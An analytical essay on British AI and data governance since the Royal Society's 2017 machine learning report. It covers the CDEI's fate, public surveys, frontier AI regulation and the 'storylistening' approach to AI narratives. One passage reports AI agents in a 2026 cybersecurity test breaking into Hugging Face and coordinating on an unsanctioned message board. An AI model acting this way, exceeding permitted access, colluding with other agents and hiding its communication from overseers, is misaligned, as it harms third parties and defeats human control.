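The list of seven questions is useful mainly because it makes a minister consider more than safety. For example, driverless cars could be safer than human drivers and still put taxi drivers out of work. The list includes no method for weighing one answer against another, so people can still disagree after using it.

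### No general rules for machine learning

The working group concluded that there should be no governance structure for machine learning as such. The Royal Society gave three reasons:

1. Machine learning algorithms are computer programs with an enormous range of uses, and nobody would propose one set of rules for all computer programs.
2. Most uses are uncontroversial. A company that uses machine learning to save energy in a warehouse does not need a new regulator.
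3. The difficult questions have different answers in different fields. Transport bodies know how to test vehicles, medical regulators know how to validate a diagnostic tool, and financial regulators understand lending.

The group accepted that existing law might leave gaps, but wanted specific rules to fill them. This was compatible with what the public had said, though they had not clearly asked for it. Participants wanted independent oversight without too much regulation, and had no settled view of what form the oversight should take. One person in Huddersfield wanted a body to look at "this sort of thing", and another wanted an international one.

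### A steward for data

The group thought that data, by contrast, should have one new framework covering how organisations collect, share and use it. It left the details to a joint project with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. The plant biologist Ottoline Leyser and the lawyer Genevra Richardson chaired that project.

Data needs a general framework because it moves between sectors, and a regulator that deals with only one sector would see only part of the problem. In 2016 the insurer Admiral planned to analyse young customers' Facebook posts to estimate how safely they drove, but Facebook blocked the plan. Participants in the dialogue had a similar worry, that a supermarket might sell their shopping records to an insurer.

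*Data management and use* (Leyser and Richardson, 2017) proposed a set of principles and a new body. The overarching principle was that data governance should promote human flourishing, meaning that data should serve people and communities and not the other way round. The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) lists four more specific principles: protect individual and collective rights, make trade-offs openly and inclusively, learn from success and failure, and strengthen existing democratic governance.

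"Human flourishing" is too broad to settle many disputes. A hospital that shares records for cancer research and a patient who refuses to share them can both appeal to it. The principle about trade-offs is more useful here, because it requires the hospital to explain what patients would gain and lose, and to consult them before deciding.

The new body was to be a steward for the whole system, making sure that somebody was anticipating problems, setting standards, and enforcing rules or compensating people for harm. It would not replace existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. The academies wanted it to be independent of government and industry, expert across disciplines and connected to the public. They also wanted it to be "durable and visible" and "tightly coupled to decision processes".

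### What became of the steward

The government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the November 2017 budget. In *The importance of governance in today's data driven world* (2018), Lisa Davis, who was head of policy at the British Academy, called the centre "in part a direct response" to the academies' proposal. She also feared that it would become "one of many talking shops" and produce one-off reports on abstract issues.

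In their response to the government's consultation, the British Academy and Royal Society asked for public dialogue to be more prominent in the Centre's work. They supported plans to establish the Centre in law, but without regulatory powers, which might discourage organisations from approaching it. They suggested that regulators might later have to take account of its advice.

Parliament never gave the Centre that legal basis. The Centre became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. The announcement, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, described its role as developing tools and techniques to help organisations adopt AI responsibly, which is useful but much narrower than stewardship. In January 2025 the department moved the unit's work into other teams, according to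 the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). A minister maintained that the new name had not changed the remit, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

The Centre lasted just over six years and was never independent of government, so it failed two of the academies' main tests. The academies' own advice may have contributed a little. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use* describes a seminar in October 2017 where participants praised the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority as a model of early action. But that authority exists by statute and licenses clinics, so ministers can't close it by reorganising a department.

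The other successor, the Ada Lovelace Institute, did better than the Centre, which was inside government and did not last. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, was already planning an independent body on the ethics of data and AI, with both academies among its partners, and this became the Institute in 2018. The academies expected the Centre to deal with known or foreseeable problems and the Institute to look further ahead. The Institute is still independent and does a good deal of public research, but no minister or regulator has to listen to it. Britain never had the single steward the academies wanted.

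### Public attitudes since 2016

The Ada Lovelace Institute's own research is a good check on the 2016 results, and it found a similar pattern. In November and December 2022, it surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain about 17 uses of AI with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the two institutes' report on the survey, found that 72% were concerned about driverless cars and 71% about autonomous weapons, while nine in ten thought AI was beneficial for detecting the risk of cancer.

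This survey was better designed than the 2016 one in that it asked about benefits and concerns separately. In 2016, someone who saw large benefits and large risks could only answer that they were equal. Even for cancer detection, 56% of respondents in 2022 worried that people would rely too heavily on the technology instead of on professional judgement. Because the question changed, the 2016 and 2022 figures can't be compared to measure a trend.

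When the institutes asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulation and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human. The institutes also asked how much explanation an AI decision needs. Only 31% gave the most common answer, that humans should make the final decisions and be able to explain them, which supports Craig's warning not to assume that the public always wants a human to approve a decision.

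ChatGPT came out two weeks after the interviews began, so these results mostly predate public experience of chatbots. The two institutes repeated the survey in late 2024 with about 3,500 people across the UK and published the results in March 2025. The share who wanted laws and regulation had risen to 72%. People were more concerned about all six uses that both surveys covered, but thought them about as beneficial as before. About 40% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

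The finding that 9% of people knew the term "machine learning" is therefore only of historical interest, but the finding that people judge AI by what it is used for has held up well. Opinions of AI as a whole are a less reliable guide. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of British and American surveys, describes mixed feelings that may lean towards concern and vary between surveys. A minister would learn more from answers about a particular use than from the share of people who are "for" or "against" AI.

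### Sector rules and frontier AI

British policy has mostly followed the working group's advice. A 2023 white paper set out five general principles, such as safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science and technology department in July 2026, and the AI minister now works from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. A former government adviser quoted in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* expects a period of "policy flux", so the sector-based approach may not last.

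The case for regulating AI by its use is still strong where the danger comes from the use. Similar software could recommend films and diagnose patients, but a wrong recommendation wastes an evening, while a wrong diagnosis can kill someone. A medical regulator already knows what evidence to ask for and can withdraw approval. A law about a technique would cover many harmless products and might fail to cover a dangerous one built in another way.

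This approach suits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, less well. In 2017 a typical system did one job, and the regulator for that job could examine it. Now a hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model. If it has a serious fault, three regulators have to discover it separately, and none of them has authority over the developer. Some dangers, such as a model that helps criminals break into computers, belong to no sector. The academies wanted a general body for data because data is used across sectors, and the same reasoning now applies to models.

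Three proposals before the US Congress take this view. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have frontier models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals avoid the working group's first two objections because they would apply to a few very capable models, not to software in a warehouse. The third objection is harder to answer, because a central regulator can test what a model can do but knows much less about how a hospital will use it. Such a regulator could also delay useful products, and it would need to keep revising its definition of "frontier".

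The two approaches can work together. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bases most of its requirements on how people use a system, and adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Britain could keep its sector regulators in charge of how AI is used and give one body legal power over frontier developers. That seems the better arrangement, and it would keep most of the 2017 advice.

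Public opinion does not settle whether there should be one regulator or several. In the 2022 survey, 41% wanted an independent regulator to be responsible for safety, more than chose any other option, but they may not mind how many regulators there are. Organisers of a new public dialogue could ask participants directly. They could describe a fault in a single model used by a hospital, a bank and a school, then ask who should have found the fault and who should have the power to switch the model off.

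## Stories as evidence: AI narratives and storylistening

When the Royal Society published its machine learning report in 2017, a broadsheet newspaper illustrated its coverage with a photograph of the Terminator, the killer robot from the 1984 film. Craig writes that the picture caused her "extreme frustration", but also curiosity, and that the two together drove her to write her 2019 book. She thought the picture might be only an icon that attracts attention, an image with a tinge of fear and loathing that influences public opinion and then policy, or a metaphor for global forces that nobody can stop. She thinks scientists and politicians need to know which it is.

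Her list leaves out a fourth reading, that the picture is a crude warning about the real danger of people building machines and then losing control of them. Few officials took that danger seriously in 2017, but many do now.

### The AI narratives project

In 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ran their joint project on AI narratives, which covered stories from epic poems to news reports. It grew partly out of questions raised in the Society's public dialogue. Across four workshops, more than 150 experts discussed the history of these stories, the lessons of earlier technologies, the influence of stories on AI research, and what journalists, artists and scientists could do differently.

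Seven people wrote up the results in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in December 2018. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives* lists Craig first, but the report lists the team alphabetically, so it is unclear who led the writing. The team said they had summarised the discussions and had not done a systematic review. By the standards for evidence synthesis that Craig had helped to promote a few months earlier, the report was informed opinion rather than a synthesis.

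Participants noticed that stories in English usually give AI a body, and usually a human one. The habit is at least as old as the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak. Writers imagine AI this way because people take themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs, and because films need actors. Most real AI has no body. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) mentions systems that help doctors detect breast cancer and emergency services respond to floods. A few writers have imagined AI without a body, such as E. M. Forster in "The Machine Stops" (1909), where humanity depends on one vast system until it fails.

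The stories also tend towards extremes of hope and fear, partly because a perfect world makes a dull plot. They come from a narrow group of people. Women and people of colour find it harder to get their stories heard, and stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man. In the film *Ex Machina*, a man judges whether a female robot has human-like intelligence, and her maker chose him because he would find her attractive. Commercial pressures keep the range narrow, since studios back films that resemble earlier successes and newspapers in a hurry use familiar pictures. In Japan, by contrast, the most familiar intelligent machine is Doraemon, a podgy, friendly robot cat.

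The team expected several kinds of harm from this. Inflated hopes could create a bubble, and public confidence would suffer when it burst. False fears could draw attention away from biased decisions and loss of privacy, or stop people using something beneficial. Governments might regulate too much out of fear, or too little because they expected the technology to turn out well without intervention. Research money might go to whatever was most hyped. These harms are all plausible, but a theory that predicts both too much regulation and too little is hard to refute, because almost any bad policy would fit it.

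### Nuclear power, GM crops and climate change

The second workshop brought together scientists and others involved in three earlier debates. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still using the phrase against the nuclear industry decades later. But the fear raised by images of mushroom clouds also did some good, because it helped make engineers and regulators take safety seriously from the start. The team concluded that credible scenarios agreed by the main parties can help the public discuss an uncertain technology. Craig had used scenarios in this way at Foresight.

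Genetically modified crops became a "lightning rod", a term Craig also uses in her book, for worries about globalisation and corporate power. People asked who would benefit, and the involvement of large companies made many suspicious. The team thought AI was most like GM crops in this respect, because a few companies control much of it. With climate change, scientists and the public understood terms such as "uncertainty" and "low confidence" differently, and harm decades away gave people little reason to act.

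These accounts are useful for showing how a debate can go wrong, but they are weak evidence that stories caused the outcomes, because they rest on the experience of a few participants. The accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima would have frightened people whatever stories they had heard before.

The team advised against trying to control what people say about AI, calling this "neither achievable nor desirable". They wanted a wider range of authors, more stories about everyday uses, images drawn from ant colonies or human organisations, and more public dialogue. This advice is sensible even if stories have little effect, because it requires few resources and nobody has to suppress anything. The Royal Society's announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), was less careful. It called for more diverse portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of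 the technology". Such confidence is good only if it is warranted, and a scientific academy that promotes stories to secure it is trying to persuade.

### Do stories change what people think?

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, two of whom were members of the team, reported an online survey of 1,078 people from a market research panel, weighted to represent the UK population. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% mentioned robots. Respondents then rated four hopes and four fears from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), without being told which were which. The researchers counted only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

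| Story | AI might... | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Immortality | Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Obsolescence | Replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
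| Alienation | Be preferred to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising | Become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

People were more concerned than excited about six of the eight, including two that the researchers meant as hopes. About 62% felt unable to influence how AI develops, and some of them said nobody would ask them.

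The survey did not test whether stories cause these views, and its results give some reason to doubt it. People were as concerned about alienation, which 20% had heard of, as about obsolescence, which 55% had heard of. If hearing frightening stories were the main cause of fear, the better-known idea should have caused more concern. The comparison is rough because the wording of the two overlapped. Many respondents seem to have formed their view of alienation when they read about it in the questionnaire. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI, and two named *The Terminator*. As Cave and colleagues acknowledge, that is too few to support a conclusion, and people may not know where their ideas came from.

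Experiments are better suited to the question. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) asked Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. Those who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons, and reminding heavy viewers of such films strengthened the pattern. The first result could mean that different sorts of people watch different films. The second is better evidence that the stories affect opinion, but only among people who already knew them well.

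In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the fear that dramatic stories crowd out ordinary problems. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the US and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. So stories can shift opinion, at least for a short time, but the experiments did not find the distraction that the 2018 team expected to be one of the main harms. An experiment with headlines cannot show what decades of films do, or whether ministers with little time are more easily distracted than the public.

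There is less evidence that stories influence policy. In *Storylistening*, Dillon and Craig (2022) cite Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, who said the film *Contagion* showed him the importance of an early vaccine strategy. That is one politician's account of his own thinking, and vaccine experts were giving the same advice. The evidence that stories influence AI researchers is stronger. In qualitative research, Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard found that stories play a part in researchers' choice of career, research topics and thinking about ethics.

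### Human-like AI and the fears of 2018

The AI narratives report relies partly on a premise about the technology. It says that many narratives concern things "decades if not centuries away", and that human-like AI might never be possible. That view was common in 2018 but is much harder to defend now. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. The models are still uneven. When Epoch AI asked two of them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, both failed (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). People can reasonably disagree about whether to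 call such systems human-like, but no government should now plan on having decades to prepare.

The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from GO-Science, the office Craig once led, is more cautious. It treats the abilities and safety of the most advanced models as unknown and sets out five scenarios for the years to 2030.

Governments now routinely deal with some fears that the 2018 team classed as extreme. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Britain's AI Security Institute already studies such risks, and the SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals before the US Congress, would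 make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

The team's point about bodies has held up much better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were software, with many copies working together, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. A red-eyed metal skeleton is a poor guide to such agents. In a 2022 talk with Dillon at the Oxford Martin School, Craig recalled that many people had recently been concerned about the public's worries about humanoid robots, and called this "a distracting conversation". She was right about the robots, but anyone who also dismissed the fear of losing control made a mistake, as *The Terminator* itself shows. The film's enemy is Skynet, a military computer network, and the robot is only one of its weapons. The newspaper picture shows the robot but leaves out the network, which is the part of the story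 most relevant to real AI.

### Storylistening

Craig and Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, met this kind of problem in the narratives project and wrote *Storylistening* (2021) in response. They define a story broadly, as a consistent causal account of a system with agents in it, so a novel, a rumour and a company's account of itself all count. Storylistening is the expert study of such stories to inform a public decision. It produces what they call narrative evidence, which they always intend to be used alongside other evidence.

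*From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence* (Dillon, Craig and Tasker, 2026) distinguishes storytelling, which aims to persuade, from storylistening, which aims to inform. A department is storytelling when it commissions a cheerful film about AI in hospitals, and storylistening when it asks scholars what existing stories reveal about how patients and doctors imagine such systems. The line is not always clear. Morgan (2026), in *Travelling tales?*, points out that scientists make narratives to understand their own work, and that these can carry findings into policy. She suggests that the surprising ones may travel best. That is a reason for caution, because surprising findings are not more likely to be true.

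The framework is based on four functions of stories. In the 2022 talk, Craig sketched how they might help with AI and employment, and examples from her and Dillon's other work can extend that sketch a little. Suppose a minister wants to know how AI will change jobs and what the government should do.

Stories can offer different points of view. In the usual story, a robot replaces one person. Dillon suggests looking at stories about alien intelligences, which show how many forms intelligence could take and draw attention to systems spread across an organisation. A minister might then ask who assigns the work, sets the pay and answers for mistakes when software does part of each of these tasks.

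**Collective identities.** Stories help people form groups and see themselves as members. Dillon's research on what AI researchers read is one example, and Craig mentions work in which people whose jobs were under threat made up their own stories. A minister could learn from those workers' stories whether they see themselves as, for example, a profession with standards to defend or individuals competing with a machine, which would affect how they respond to an offer of retraining.

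**Models.** Like a scientific model, a story can leave out most of the world so that people can reason about the rest. Craig thinks stories about distributed decision-making could suggest new ways of organising labour. She did not name any in the talk, but "The Machine Stops" would be a candidate. Its people have relied on the Machine for so long that they cannot repair it. This raises the question of who will be able to check AI's work in twenty years if firms stop hiring beginners now.

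**Anticipation.** Craig expects new kinds of companies to appear in science fiction and in the stories people already tell each other. Officials could ask how employment law would apply to a firm that has customers and profits but almost no staff.

Craig claims only that the exercise produces questions. Economists would still have to find out whether firms are hiring fewer beginners, and a good economist might have thought of the question without reading Forster. The exercise is worth the effort if it regularly produces questions that the usual experts miss.

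### Which stories, and who reads them?

One of several objections from the audience at the talk was that publishers and studios favour stories like those that have already sold, so a collection of well-known stories will have a commercial bias. Dillon replied that this is why experts are needed, because scholars know obscure works as well as famous ones. She mentioned *Conceiving Ada*, a 1997 film in which the AI appears as a dog and a bird. Craig was asked a similar question about whose stories get told, and said that a good exercise would deliberately seek out stories people rarely hear. Both answers are reasonable, but they leave the choice of stories to scholars, who will have preferences too.

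Another questioner thought the framework too static, because a story changes with the teller and the audience. Craig said officials facing a pandemic need to use what already exists, though she also wants to study the stories people create during public dialogues. Someone else asked why the authors leave out emotion. They accept that stories move people, but think discussion often stops there. Dillon added that she had found no evidence that the empathy created by stories makes readers behave better.

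Interpretation is a harder problem. Tasker, Dillon and Craig (2025), in *How to do evidence synthesis*, admit that a literary scholar might struggle to be equally fair to the socialist Edward Bellamy and to Ayn Rand, whose novels inspired American libertarians. They propose that scholars either declare their approach or compare several as impartially as they can.

Checking a result is harder still. Dillon and Craig argue that rigour in the humanities comes from much the same things as in science, including thorough knowledge of earlier work, close attention to the object of study, and peer review. *Storylistening* (Dillon, 2022), a conference paper on science fiction and AI, adds that stories need the same cautions as scientific models. But people can compare a flood model's predictions with actual floods, whereas Dillon and Craig's examples of anticipation mostly come from hindsight, such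 as the 1990s Don DeLillo novels that they connect with the 2008 financial crisis. Scholars have thousands of novels to choose from, so they can find one that anticipated almost anything.

Two tests would help. Teams could independently study stories for the same policy question to see how far their conclusions agree. Scholars could also publish their predictions, along with the stories they considered and rejected, before the outcome is known.

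### The nuclear and space projects

Dillon, Craig and Tasker draw on two practical trials in their 2026 paper. The first was on nuclear policy. An advisory board commissioned ten papers of up to 1,500 words, each on a different area of literature. The writers received a summary of interviews with seven practitioners so that they knew what policymakers wanted to find out. Their papers were the starting point for a workshop of researchers and practitioners.

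The second project, on the future uses of space, was larger. Its steering group included people from the European Space Agency and the Government Office for Science, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Future uses of space* (2025). Seven scholars wrote papers of 7,000 to 8,000 words on subjects such as science fiction about terraforming, the protection of dark skies, and the habit of describing space as a frontier or an ocean. The project team often found it more productive to synthesise the stories themselves than what critics had written about them. Their findings covered the politics of space, including who owns and governs it, and what the public understands and believes about space.

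Tasker and colleagues cite a long discussion of "networked governance", in which many bodies share control, as an example of what the method adds. This is a fairly modest result. The final report, *Reading the Stars* (2024), is modest too, and expresses the hope that each reader will find "a moment of easy surprise". The trials show that literary scholars can write briefly, on time and to a policy question, which many people in government would have doubted. But the trials provide no evidence that a minister decided anything differently, and nobody could compare two readings of the same material because each scholar had a separate subject.

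Dillon and colleagues conclude that policymakers need "plural, innovative and novel evidence", or PINE, which includes stories. Craig took this as the subject of a seminar at Durham University on 19 October 2026. In her abstract, *The cases for plural, innovative and novel evidence to inform public reasoning*, Craig (2026) writes that governments often reach first for "the scientific and the quantified" on subjects including AI, climate change and badgers, and that this is far from sufficient and sometimes even counter-productive. She also planned to ask where investment in other kinds of evidence would bring benefits soonest, and suggested underground living and fairness between generations as possible answers. AI would also be a good choice, because *Storylistening* has a case study of it but neither of the two trials was about it, and because policymakers could check some of the results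 within a year or two.
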